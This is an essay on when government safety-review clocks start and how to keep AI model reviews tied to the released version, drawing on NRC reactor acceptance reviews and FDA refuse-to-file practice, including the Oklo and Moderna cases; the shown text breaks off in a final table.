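# When a safety review's clock starts, and how to keep the review tied to the AI model that is released

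## What a review clock is, and why AI models change while it runs

A review clock is the period within which a regulator must, or aims to, decide on a company's submission. Nuclear and drug regulators have used such clocks for decades. Governments have now begun asking to examine large artificial intelligence (AI) models before release, and they too must decide when the period begins. They also have to decide what a finding applies to, which is less of a problem for the older regulators. A drug company does not usually alter a pill while the agency is reviewing it, but AI developers keep training and adjusting their models until shortly before release, often while outsiders are testing them. A finding about one version may therefore not hold for the next.

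Regulators have deadlines because delay harms people other than the officials who decide. An official can expect much more blame for clearing a dangerous product than for clearing a good one a year late, even though patients go without the good product during that year and the company has to pay its staff before the product earns money. A deadline counters that incentive and lets the applicant plan. But reviewers who run out of time must either approve a product they have not finished examining or reject it for that reason alone.

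A government that sets the length of a review therefore has to weigh the drawbacks of a longer review against those of a shorter one. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages AI developers, without requiring them, to give the government early access to their most advanced models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), he had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned about stifling innovation, and the only substantive difference between the two texts was the length of the access period. The draft allowed 90 days, while the signed order allows up to 30.

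### Three places to start the clock

The simplest rule starts the clock on the day the submission arrives. That date is hard to dispute, and the applicant knows at once when to expect an answer. But a company can then start the clock with an incomplete submission and supply the rest later, which leaves reviewers less time to assess the full submission.

A regulator can protect itself by starting the clock only when it has found the submission complete. Staff first do a completeness check, a short look at whether the file contains enough to review, without judging its merits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, counts its review deadlines from docketing, its formal acceptance of an application. This is meant to give the regulator control over the start, but it also lets an agency with a backlog prolong the check and still report that it met every deadline, because the official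 clock covers only part of the applicant's wait.

The remaining option, which the June order uses, is to count backwards from the developer's planned release date. According to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, officials must design a voluntary framework under which a developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The period therefore ends when outside partners first get the model, which may be before the public does. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for this period.

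Counting back from the release date suits companies that fear losing weeks to rivals, because the developer keeps its planned date. Delays shorten the review instead. If access does not work for the first ten days, or the documents arrive ten days late, the reviewers have 20 days instead of 30 unless the developer agrees to postpone the release. This clock also has no natural place for a completeness check, and it assumes that a finished model exists 30 days before release, which is usually not the case.

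### How developers finish a model

A large language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, describes the usual order of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), and rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones (reinforcement learning). Post-training includes safety training, which changes the weights so that the model learns to refuse dangerous requests.

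The developer then adds safeguards outside the model's weights. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model's release, lists several safeguards against misuse for hacking: monitoring conversations, acting against individual accounts, and basing access on how far the company trusts the user. The system released to the public includes both the weights and the safeguards.

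The *International AI Safety Report* notes that in practice these stages often overlap, that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, and that updates continue after release. It also notes that outsiders know little about how the most advanced models are made, so the details have to come from developers who publish everything. One of them is the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) how it made a family of six models.

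The largest of the six went through 450,000 steps of pre-training, each a small adjustment of the weights, and then "mid-training" on more carefully chosen data and longer texts. From the final mid-training version, the team separately trained five specialists, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It merged their weights into a single model, which took a few minutes, then tested the result and fine-tuned it once more to address the remaining gaps. This post-training took 13.3 days of running time, excluding pauses between stages. A reviewer who asked for "the model" on the third day would have found five partly trained specialists, none of them intended for release.

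Developers save many copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, mostly for routine reasons. Training on a large cluster often fails, and a checkpoint lets developers resume without starting over. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or about 1,800 over the largest model's pre-training. It deleted older ones along the way, keeping roughly one per 5,000 steps for evaluation. In 40 cases the fault had begun before the newest checkpoint, so the engineers returned to an earlier one, once discarding more than 4,000 steps. Checkpoints also serve as the starting point for the next stage of training, and outside researchers study them. The team published 380 across the six models, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies another open release with a checkpoint from every major stage of training.

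Companies that keep their weights private also use checkpoints for safety testing. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes testing several snapshots against the company's risk thresholds during training, then making a final judgement that considered both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version, one without safeguards, on biology tasks and reported the highest score that any snapshot reached on each task. This is a sensible way to estimate the upper limit of what the model can do, because safeguards can fail and a single snapshot may score below another. Most of the other results come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on, so readers need to check which version produced a given score.

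The choice of checkpoint matters more than it once did. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training techniques and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models. If so, capability is rising during the stage of development when outsiders tend to get access. Two checkpoints a week apart might still be almost indistinguishable, so the time between them is not enough to establish how much the model has changed.

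### Who tests models before release

Five outside bodies recur in developers' accounts of pre-deployment evaluation, meaning tests on a model before its release:

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body, set up in 2023, that has studied more than 30 advanced systems; UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, and the strength of safeguards.
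- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, is its American counterpart.
- METR, a non-profit organisation, measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own, and accepts no payment for the work.
- Apollo Research looks for signs that a model would deceive its developers or users.
- SecureBio specialises in biological risks; one of its tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies.

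All five need the developer's cooperation to see a model before its release, and politics can interfere with that cooperation. In October 2026, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, and had then reversed the decision (carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

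When outside testers do get access, they often get a checkpoint that is not the final one. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects what developers have disclosed. An AI model did much of the research, and miclchen urges readers to check the original sources. According to the post, SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, and outside testers of GPT-4o in 2024 worked on snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, before the model's launch on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken a significant amount of time.

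Testers receive provisional versions mainly because of scheduling. Developers want to release soon after they finish, so a tester who waits for the final weights has only the few days in between. Early access also leaves time to act on what the testers find. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the developer decides on release. One would expect a model in the middle of such a cycle to be provisional.

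Testers sometimes receive the final model. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max some months earlier, METR examined failed runs by an earlier checkpoint to learn whether the model or the test was at fault. METR disclosed this modest use of an older version. In other cases, the released model has differed from the one the testers saw.

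### Thirty days, three versions

An invented case shows how starting the clock early can conflict with reviewing the model that is released. A developer plans to release on day 30, and the reviewers have 30 days. On day 0, the developer can offer version A, which is partway through post-training. Another round of reinforcement learning produces version B on day 12. Safety training and new filters produce version C, the version users will get, on day 24.

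| How the clock runs | Answer due | Days of testing on C | What the finding describes | Delay to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts on day 0; reviewers stay with A | Day 30 | 0 | A, which nobody will use | None |
| Starts on day 0; reviewers switch to each new version | Day 30 | 6 | C, after six days' work | None |
| Starts on day 24, when C is ready | Day 54 | 30 | C | 24 days |

A review window counted back from release opens in one of the upper two rows, unless the developer leaves a finished model idle for a month. The dates in the example are plausible. If the K2 Team had released its largest model as soon as training ended, a 30-day window would have opened more than two weeks before post-training began. A commercial developer may well spend longer on post-training, in which case the window would open during that stage and the first version reviewers see would still be provisional.

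The clock could start on day 0 and restart whenever the model changes. The answer would then arrive on day 54, as in the bottom row, though the reviewers would have had 24 days to prepare. But suppose the reviewers discover on day 8 that version A helps with a dangerous request. If the developer fixes this in version B, the wait starts again. The developer therefore has some reason to leave small faults alone, or to save changes for after the release, when no clock is running.

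How bad the case in the middle row is depends on how much of the work on A and B carries over to C, which varies with the kind of change. A new filter leaves the weights alone, so measurements of what the unfiltered model can do should still hold, but tests of the safeguards would not. For certain kinds of malicious request, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, so a result from one set of safeguards is a poor guide to another. A further round of reinforcement learning changes the weights, so reviewers cannot rely on any earlier result without rerunning at least some of the tests.

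## Accepting an application for review: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

An applicant has to decide what its product is and describe it before reviewers can reach a finding about it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, tries to make sure of this before its clock starts, through a completeness check called an acceptance review. It dockets the applications that pass. Since 2024 Congress has counted deadlines for some applications from the date of docketing, and from October 2026 a cap on the NRC's fees also runs from that date.

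### Before the application arrives

The NRC encourages companies to talk to its staff long before they apply. The NRC's *Acceptance Review Process for Early Site Permit, Design Certification, and Combined License* (2014), a new-reactor staff instruction since replaced by another, LIC-117, describes a voluntary "readiness assessment". The staff read a draft of the application, look for missing information and for technical or policy problems that could delay docketing, and learn about unfamiliar parts of the design. They planned to schedule the assessment at least six months before the company expected to apply. Under NRC guidance, a readiness assessment does not determine whether the staff will docket the application.

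According to NRC's *Identify a Preliminary Timeline for your Application*, a web page for prospective applicants, companies that complete the recommended work before applying may get a review several months shorter than the usual schedule. This depends partly on whether they avoid significant design changes during the review. But the total wait may shrink by less, because the official figures leave out the months of preparation. The company would have to do some of that work anyway, though, and correcting a draft is usually cheaper than correcting an application that a full team is already reading.

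### From submission to docketing

eCFR's *Filing of application*, the online text of section 2.101 of the NRC's regulations, sets out the formal steps. The NRC at first treats a reactor application as "tendered", meaning that the agency has received it but not yet accepted it, and makes a copy public. If the staff check only for completeness, they generally decide within 30 days. In selected cases the Commission, the panel that heads the agency, can have them judge technical adequacy as well, and they then generally take up to 60 days. In 2007 the Commission asked for this wider check on applications for combined licences, which allow a company both to build and to run a plant. The staff have also applied it to reactor designs and to early site permits, which approve a location for a plant independently of any particular design.

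If the application passes, the staff give it a docket number and ask the company for further copies. The formal docketing date is the day the NRC receives those copies, so a company that sends them late delays the start of its review. If the application fails, the staff tell the company which parts are deficient.

A company can submit a large reactor application in parts. It can send its environmental and safety information up to six months apart, and the NRC can docket whichever part is complete. A company that wants permission for some early construction can submit the rest of its application up to 18 months after the first part. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC accepts Fermi America's partial license application for review* describes a 2025 example, in which Fermi America sent general, financial and environmental information on 17 June and technical chapters on 20 August. The NRC accepted them in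 a letter of 5 September, although the company had not yet submitted the portions about its own site. In such a case, an outsider cannot tell from the word "docketed" whether the NRC has the whole application.

### What counts as sufficient information

The staff need a test that is stricter than counting chapters but takes much less time than the review itself. For changes to existing licences, NRC's *Acceptance Review Procedures*, apparently an early draft of the instruction now numbered LIC-109, told staff to accept an application if it "reasonably appears to contain sufficient technical information, both in scope and depth". The information had to be enough for the staff to complete the review in an appropriate time and reach their own judgement on safety. One rough measure was the number and seriousness of the questions that came up on a first reading.

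In 2014, the NRC raised the standard for accepting new reactor applications. Previously, an application needed enough information for the staff to begin their review. The 2014 instruction required enough for them to conduct the review within a "predictable timeframe", which at the time meant 30 months for a combined licence and 42 months for a design. The change matters because a company can easily supply enough to keep reviewers busy for months before it has done an analysis they will need later.

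The draft instruction on licence changes includes worked examples. In one, a company with several reactors at a site wants to change how it estimates the radioactive release in an accident. NRC guidance calls for analyses of four accidents, but the company has completed only three for its first reactor and promises the others later. The staff should not accept the application. If the company had finished the analyses but forgotten to include some, it could send them within 10 to 15 days, and the staff might accept the application. In another example, a company asks to run its reactor at higher power and relies partly on an accident analysis that the NRC is still reviewing under a separate request. The staff should wait until they have decided on the earlier request. This rule avoids a risk that AI reviewers take when they rely on results from an unfinished checkpoint.

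If the acceptance review finds only small gaps, the staff accept the application and ask about them during the review itself. If the gaps are serious but the company can fill them quickly, the staff call the company within a week, explain what is missing, and follow up with a letter that sets a deadline, typically 10 to 15 days from the call. The company can argue during the call that the information is unnecessary, but the staff decide. If the supplement does not arrive or fails to answer the staff's concerns, the staff send a refusal within two days. The company may withdraw first, but the NRC still lists the deficiencies in its letter so that companies preparing similar requests can learn from them. When staff find a very serious gap early, they can stop reading and return the application, warning the company that they have not checked the rest.

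### Two applications in dates

In its February 2026 notice on a site in North Carolina, *Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC; Belews Creek; Belews Creek Early Site Permit Application* (2026), the NRC explained that docketing the application did not prevent the agency from asking for more information, and did not predict whether it would grant the permit. The notice also gave anyone whose interests the project might affect 60 days to request a hearing. After that, they would have to show good cause for being late.

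A day after Duke applied, SMR, LLC, part of the reactor company Holtec, applied to build two small reactors, Pioneer 1 and 2, at the Palisades site in Michigan. The NRC's *SMR, LLC; Pioneer Units 1 and 2; Phased Construction Permit Application* (2026) covers the first part of the company's application, which includes a request to begin some early construction.

| Step | Belews Creek | Pioneer, part one |
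|---|---|---|
| Company applies | 30 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| NRC first publishes notice that it has the application | 7 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
| NRC accepts the application | 9 February 2026 (41 days) | 13 February 2026 (44 days) |
| NRC publishes the chance to request a hearing | 9 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 |
| Last day to request a hearing | 10 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 |
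| Final safety and environmental reviews due | No date in the notice | March 2027 |

(The Belews Creek notice gives the year of docketing as 2025, before Duke had applied, but the acceptance letter is from 2026.)

Both checks took longer than the 30 days that the regulation gives for completeness alone, but less than the 60 days for the wider check. The NRC set the March 2027 date in its acceptance letter to SMR (NRC, 2026), so it is too early to tell from this case whether the staff keep the dates they promise at docketing. If they finish at the end of March 2027, SMR will have waited about 15 months since it applied, with about a tenth of that spent on the acceptance review. The NRC, which counts from acceptance, would put the review at about 13 and a half months. Even then SMR would not have a decision, because the Commission has to hold a hearing and make its own findings.

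### Deadlines in the ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, sets deadlines for certain combined licence applications. NRC's *Combined License Review Performance and Reporting* (2026), a notice to applicants, lists the deadlines, which run from the date the NRC accepts an application for docketing: 18 months to complete its safety evaluation and environmental review, 24 months to complete any hearings, and 25 months to decide.

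Congress imposed the fixed timetable only where NRC staff had already examined something close to the proposed design and location. The NRC must already have certified the design or licensed a substantially similar one. The site must have a licensed commercial reactor, have had one in the past, or lie directly next to such a site and have similar characteristics. The company must not be under an order suspending or revoking a licence. If the NRC misses a deadline, its senior official must tell the Commission within 30 days, and a delay of 90 days requires a report to Congress with a plan for finishing the review.

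President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, requires the NRC to write rules that set an 18-month limit for a final decision on an application to build and run a new reactor of any type. This is seven months less than the Act allows for familiar designs, and a year less than the 30 months the NRC planned for a combined licence in 2014.

The order starts the 18 months at "the first required step in the regulatory process", not at docketing, according to the text on govinfo, the government's document archive. Pre-application meetings cannot be that step, because they are voluntary. The most natural reading is that the period begins when the company submits its application, in which case the acceptance review takes up a month or two of the 18. But the NRC may prefer to begin at docketing, since the standard timetables in its *Generic schedules* already run from the end of the acceptance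 review.

The first reading is hard to apply to applications submitted in parts. SMR has up to 18 months after its first submission to send in the rest of the Pioneer application. If the order's clock had started on 31 December 2025, it would run out around the company's deadline for completing the application. The NRC would have to start the clock later for such companies, or use different clocks for the early construction permission and the full permit.

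The order allows the NRC to stop the clock only for "applicant failure", so the NRC cannot stop it just because its own staff are overloaded or find a question hard.

According to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), the NRC had nine months to propose its new rules and 18 months to issue final ones, so the final rules are due in late November 2026. In July 2026, section 2.101 still had the 30-day and 60-day targets for acceptance reviews. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* also proposes shortening the hearings in which opponents challenge an application. The agency's fee rules are already in force.

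### Fee caps that start at acceptance

The NRC charges applicants for staff time by the hour, and the law requires it to recover nearly all of its budget through fees. The executive order requires the NRC to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees. Before the caps, an applicant paid more when a review took more hours, regardless of who caused the extra work.

The NRC's *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026), a staff instruction known as LIC-118, explains how the agency caps the fees it charges for a review. When the NRC accepts a complete application on or after 1 October 2026, staff estimate the hours they need from acceptance to the final decision and convert them into dollars. The cap is this estimate or a fixed maximum for that type of application, whichever is lower. For applications it accepted earlier, staff set the cap at the lowest practicable amount. The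 NRC counts fees against the cap from the day it accepts the complete application until it issues its decision, and it cannot charge the applicant more than the cap.

The NRC may raise the cap only for applicant failure, which the rules define as a failure that is within the reasonable control of a diligent applicant, is not due to the NRC, and causes substantial delay or requires significantly more resources. A request to pause the review, late or incomplete answers to the staff's questions, and failure to send information that the applicant promised during the acceptance review can all count. Managers must approve the finding, and the new cap must again be the lowest practicable amount.

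The NRC may also find applicant failure, and charge for the additional work, if a company significantly alters the safety aspects of its design after acceptance, adds or removes systems, changes the materials of its components or submits new analytical results. The company can still change its design, but the NRC does not have to absorb the cost. This is a useful model for AI reviews, in which the developer also controls whether the product changes. It works less well for a developer under competitive pressure, which may willingly pay for more review as long as the release date does not move.

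The cap limits spending, which is only loosely related to how long a review takes. A small team working slowly could miss an 18-month deadline without reaching the cap, while a large team could reach it and still finish on time. Once a review reaches the cap, the NRC has to pay for the remaining work from other money. The review continues, and the licence is not granted automatically.

Starting the count at acceptance also gives the staff a reason to be strict about accepting applications, since hours worked before then do not count toward the cap. The instruction limits this effect for applications submitted in parts. The count begins only when the NRC accepts the last part, but the staff must consider earlier hours when they set the cap, and the total should generally stay within the fixed maximum. The instruction sets no such limit for pre-application work.

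### What happened to Oklo

The best-known case of the NRC accepting an application that turned out to lack enough information predates these deadlines and caps. On 11 March 2020 Oklo, a Californian company, applied for a combined licence for Aurora, a very small reactor it wanted to build at Idaho National Laboratory. Aurora was not to be cooled by ordinary water, unlike the commercial reactors that the NRC's guidance mainly describes. The staff docketed the application on 5 June 2020, 86 days later.

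The NRC staff divided the review into two steps, without setting a full schedule. In the first step, they would try to settle some basic questions with Oklo, including the worst credible accident that the design had to cover and which components counted as safety equipment. They would then set a schedule for the full review. The idea of docketing an application without a schedule had appeared earlier in NRC's *Acceptance Review Process for Design Certification and Combined License Applications* (2008), a draft that drew on the staff's experience with an application for the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant.

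The review never got past the first step. The staff asked for more information and did not think Oklo's answers were sufficient. On 6 January 2022 the NRC denied the application, 19 months after docketing and almost 22 months after Oklo applied. It cited missing information about potential accidents and the classification of safety systems and components, basic matters that the first step was supposed to settle. The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo could apply again.

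Under the 2014 standard, the staff should probably have refused to docket Oklo's application in 2020. The standard required that they be able to conduct the review in a predictable time, and they docketed the application without being able to say how long the review would take. A refusal in June 2020 would have given Oklo a list of the gaps a year and a half earlier and spared it a public denial. Members of the public would also not have had to decide whether to request a hearing on an application with an incomplete accident analysis.

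The staff had reasons to try to fix the application during the review. They had little experience with such designs, and a company cannot easily know how much information is enough when nobody has applied for anything similar. Some gaps may only become clear once specialists start asking detailed questions. But the staff could have asked those questions before docketing, when no review period was running. The NRC's increased emphasis on pre-application work suggests that it now prefers asking them early. The Oklo case also doesn't show how often the staff accept a thin application and successfully fix it during the review, because those cases attract little attention.

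### Strict checks and lax checks

A strict acceptance review lengthens the wait before the official clock starts. If a company spends six months on a readiness assessment and related work, and another two on the acceptance review, a decision that meets an 18-month target can still come more than two years after the company began dealing with the NRC.

The NRC's procedures limit this in three ways. The acceptance review has its own target time, the staff have to tell the company what is missing, and the agency publishes the dates of both application and acceptance. Anyone can therefore work out how long the acceptance review took, as in the table above, but not how long the pre-application work took, which a company may not want to reveal.

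If the acceptance check is lax, the staff have to collect missing information while their deadline runs, which leaves less time for assessing it. NRC's *Key Influencing Factors in Review Resources and Timeline for Operating Reactor Licensing* lists the quality of the application among the things that most affect how much staff time a review takes. The early draft of LIC-109 adds that poor applications delay other companies' reviews, because the same staff work on both. If the deadline is fixed, the staff may have to choose between missing it, denying the application, and deciding without the information they wanted.

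On balance, being too strict about accepting applications seems to do less harm than being too lenient, provided that the regulator has to answer quickly and publishes the submission date. A company refused after 30 or 60 days knows what to fix. The case for strictness is weaker for new kinds of product, because the regulator may not yet know what to require, and a long checklist from an older technology could keep out a good application.

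The proposed periods for reviewing AI models are much shorter than the NRC's. The NRC generally takes 30 days just to check that a reactor application is complete, which is as long as the entire period of government access under the June 2026 order. When an emergency request leaves no time for this check, the NRC skips it and starts the review on the day the company submits a complete application. A government with 30 days to examine a model would have to do something similar, or limit its completeness check to a day or two, enough to confirm that the access works and that the developer has sent the documents and identified the version it wants reviewed.

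## Refusing to file an application: the FDA and new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also checks that an application is complete before it starts its main review clock. For a new drug, the clock starts 60 days after the FDA receives the application, even if staff finish the check sooner. A company can therefore work out the start date on the day it applies, and the agency cannot gain time by prolonging the check.

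Staff can, however, use the 60 days to refuse the application. Few people would object to a refusal over a missing section, but refusing because they think a study was badly designed is more contentious, since the company is then rejected without a full review.

### The 60-day filing review

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the FDA its evidence on safety, effectiveness and manufacturing. Under section 314.101 of its regulations (eCFR, *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*), the FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review". If it is, the FDA files it, which starts a 180-day period for a decision, although the agency usually works to separate goal dates that it has agreed with the industry.

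The regulation lists nine grounds on which the FDA may refuse to file. Six concern paperwork: a missing application form, the wrong format, no environmental assessment, untranslated sections, and missing statements about laboratory standards or the ethical oversight of trials. Two cover duplicates of drugs the FDA has already approved. The remaining ground covers an application that "does not on its face contain" information the law requires. This ground is the most open to dispute, because the law requires evidence from adequate studies, and staff have to decide whether an inadequate study counts as a missing one.

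The FDA must also refuse to file an application if the product falls under the separate law on biological products, such as vaccines, or if an existing drug's exclusive rights still bar the application.

Applications to sell generic copies of existing drugs follow a different rule. If staff find that such an application was substantially complete when it arrived, they treat it as received on the day the company submitted it. The 180 days for the decision therefore include the time staff spend checking.

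FDA's *Good Review Practice* (2025), a manual for staff at the agency's drug centre, describes how they use the 60 days. Specialists in each discipline go through a checklist, then meet by day 30 for a priority application or day 45 for any other. The head of the review division decides whether to file the application. If the application has only small gaps, staff tell the company early and set a deadline for filling them. They do not have to read a late answer, and they cannot postpone the decision beyond day 60.

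The FDA's drug centre does not let companies build up an application in instalments. But for certain new products, the company and the FDA can agree at a meeting beforehand that some minor parts will follow within 30 days. If those parts do not arrive, the FDA refuses the whole application. The nuclear regulator is less strict on this point.

### Filing over protest

A company whose application the FDA refuses to file on one of the nine optional grounds has 30 days to ask for an informal meeting. If it still disagrees after the meeting, it can insist that the FDA file the application, with or without corrections, and the FDA must do so. This is called filing over protest. The filing date then becomes the 60th day after the company asked for the meeting. A refusal on these grounds can therefore delay a full review, but it cannot prevent one if the company insists.

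FDA's *SOPP 8404.1* (2023) describes what happens when a company insists on filing an application that the agency's vaccine centre, the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, has refused to file. The company gets back 75% of its original fee after the refusal, but has to pay a new fee to file over protest. The law firm King & Spalding's alert *FDA Issues Refuse-to-File Letter for mRNA-based Vaccine BLA* (2026) put the additional cost at $1.2 million. The application also loses any priority. Reviewers generally do not read further material from the company or ask it questions, and if they reject the application, they look at a corrected version only when they have time. A new version of these rules took effect on 1 April 2026, according to FDA's online list *Biologics Procedures (SOPPs)*.

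These terms are reasonable for a company that knows its application is incomplete but wants a place in the queue, but they are harsh on one that believes the FDA was wrong to call its application incomplete. That second company most needs reviewers who ask questions, because it and the FDA already disagree about what the evidence shows.

### Missing sections and weak studies

Under the drug centre's manual, staff should refuse to file an application only for "filing issues", which make it unreviewable, incomplete or contrary to the regulations, and leave "review issues", which need deep study and complex judgement, for the full review. According to the manual, many problems do not fit neatly into either category. Its examples fall into roughly three groups, based on what staff have to do to find the defect.

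| Defect | How staff find it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing or unreadable | Open the files and compare them with a list | No statistical section; patients without individual identifying numbers; data files that take too long to open |
| The company did not follow earlier advice | Compare the application with letters and meeting records | One main trial when the FDA had asked for more than one; a trial design the FDA had called unacceptable |
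| The studies cannot support the claim | Judge their design or results | Every trial missed its main goal and the company has no adequate explanation; a design unsuited to the claim |

Almost anyone could find the defects in the top row, and the company can usually see at once that the FDA is right. The defects in the middle row depend on a scientific judgement, but the FDA made that judgement earlier and wrote it down, so the company knew about it before applying. In the bottom row, FDA staff may be judging the studies for the first time during the filing review.

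The manual limits such judgements by leaving the acceptability of a trial's design to the review, unless the FDA has already told the company, or stated in guidance on the disease, that the design is unacceptable. But the manual also allows refusal when a design is unethical or uninterpretable, or when the trials measured something clinically irrelevant. The head of the division has to decide how bad a study must be to justify refusal.

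The filing review also checks whether the company tested the product it intends to sell, which is a central question for AI models too. If a company changes a drug's formula or manufacturing process between the main trials and the launch, the FDA expects bridging evidence, which shows that results from one version also hold for the changed one. Staff at the drug centre may refuse an application that lacks data comparing the drug used in the main trials with the drug the company plans to market. The vaccine centre's checklist includes similar data for products whose manufacturing has changed significantly. The FDA therefore treats a missing comparison as a reason not to start the review, but it can wait until the full review to judge whether a comparison is convincing.

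### How often the FDA refuses, and why

Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, could read letters that outsiders normally cannot see because they worked at the FDA. They studied applications for new drugs, and for new uses of approved drugs, that the FDA's drug centre received from 2008 to 2017. The FDA refused to file 98 of 2,475 applications (4%), in 103 letters. It refused 6.2% of the applications for new drugs and 1.9% of those for new uses.

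The letters gave 644 reasons, with a median of four per letter. Only 100 of the reasons concerned organisation or legal requirements. The rest were scientific, including 125 about chemistry and manufacturing, 102 about clinical safety and 94 about clinical effectiveness. Almost 45% of the letters cited at least one problem with effectiveness.

Chahal and colleagues classify 84.5% of the reasons as scientific, a category that includes both missing safety analyses and badly designed safety studies. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the FDA usually refuses because it finds the science unconvincing. Chahal and colleagues describe the problem mainly as missing information, so many of these defects probably belong in the top row of the table above, but the published categories don't show how many.

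In about a quarter of the letters, the FDA mentioned advice that the company had not followed, most often on trial design. At least some refusals should therefore not have surprised the companies.

By July 2019, companies had resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications, after a median of 182 days, and the FDA had approved 38 of those. The median time from original submission to approval was 784 days. That figure overstates the delay the refusals caused, since an application with serious gaps would often have taken longer anyway. Chahal and colleagues had no matched group for comparison. Four companies filed over protest, and the FDA approved none of their applications.

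Companies disclosed the existence of only 16 of the 103 letters and only 35 of the 644 reasons, and none published a full letter. The FDA generally cannot disclose a refusal while the drug remains unapproved. It may post the letter after approval, but in the study it did so a median of 34 months after sending it, with some parts blacked out. Almost two thirds of the letters were still secret in July 2019. Investors and patients therefore usually cannot check whether a refusal was justified, and other companies cannot learn from it.

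King & Spalding report that in October 2025 the FDA counted more than 200 refusals at its drug centre over the previous ten years, about twice as many as in the 2021 study. The firm notes that the figure may include applications for generic drugs, which Chahal and colleagues left out. The difference could therefore reflect a broader count, a rise in refusals, or both. The FDA also said that companies took an average of 426 days to resubmit refused applications for drugs with a new active ingredient.

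### Moderna's flu vaccine

The best-documented recent refusal came from the vaccine centre, which neither count covers. It concerned mRNA-1010, Moderna's messenger-RNA flu vaccine. In the main trial, about 40,800 adults aged 50 and over received either mRNA-1010 or a licensed standard-dose flu vaccine. US vaccine advisers prefer certain other flu vaccines, including a high-dose one, for people aged 65 and over. Doing better than the standard dose therefore does not show that mRNA-1010 is as good as the vaccines preferred for that group.

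On 3 February 2026 Vinay Prasad, then head of the vaccine centre, refused to file the application. According to King & Spalding, quoting his letter, his only reason was that the application contained no "adequate and well-controlled" trial, because the comparison group had not received the "best-available standard of care". The application was therefore "on its face, inadequate for review". Prasad added that this was consistent with the advice the FDA had given Moderna before the trial.

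Moderna disagreed and published the letter. In a statement on 10 February, Moderna (2026) quoted written advice from April 2024 in which the centre agreed that a standard-dose vaccine would be acceptable. The centre also recommended one of the preferred vaccines for participants over 65. It raised no objection before the trial began in September 2024. In August 2025, after the trial had succeeded, it asked for more analysis of the comparison and warned that this would be a "significant issue during review". Moderna says it supplied the analysis and results from a smaller trial against a high-dose vaccine.

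Moderna chose which passages to quote and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it included the recommendation it had not followed. Prasad could fairly cite that as evidence that the FDA had advised a different comparison for older people. Moderna could reply that the FDA had accepted the standard dose in writing, and that the words "during review" implied there would be a review.

In The Spokesman-Review's *FDA won’t review Moderna application for first mRNA-based flu vaccine*, Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services, initially replied that the FDA generally does not comment on its communications with individual companies. Jesse Goodman, a former head of the FDA's vaccine centre, asked in the same article why the agency would not carry out a full review, identify any gaps and discuss them in public.

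The centre's procedures mostly support Goodman. FDA's *SOPP 8404* (2025), in force since December 2025, lists "nuances of study design" among the matters for a full review. It also has the director of the relevant office, not the head of the centre, sign refusals. But staff using its checklist consider whether the main studies appear adequate and well controlled under current policy, or to the extent previously agreed with the company. Prasad could cite that item, though the reference to earlier agreements weakens his position.

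About two weeks after the letter, the FDA reversed its decision, accepted a revised application and set a goal date of 5 August 2026. BioSpace's *Moderna’s flu shot crosses FDA finish line, bouncing back from regulatory roadblock* (2026) attributes the reversal to days of strong industry criticism.

The goal date of 5 August 2026 fits a clock that started eight months earlier, on 5 December 2025. Moderna had used a voucher for a priority review, and for a new biological product with priority, the FDA aims to decide within about eight months of receiving the application. That allows 60 days for the filing review and six months after it. A standard review takes four months longer. The 60 days from 5 December ended on 3 February, the date of Prasad's letter.

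| How the FDA could have counted | Goal date |
|---|---|
| From the original submission, with priority | 5 August 2026 |
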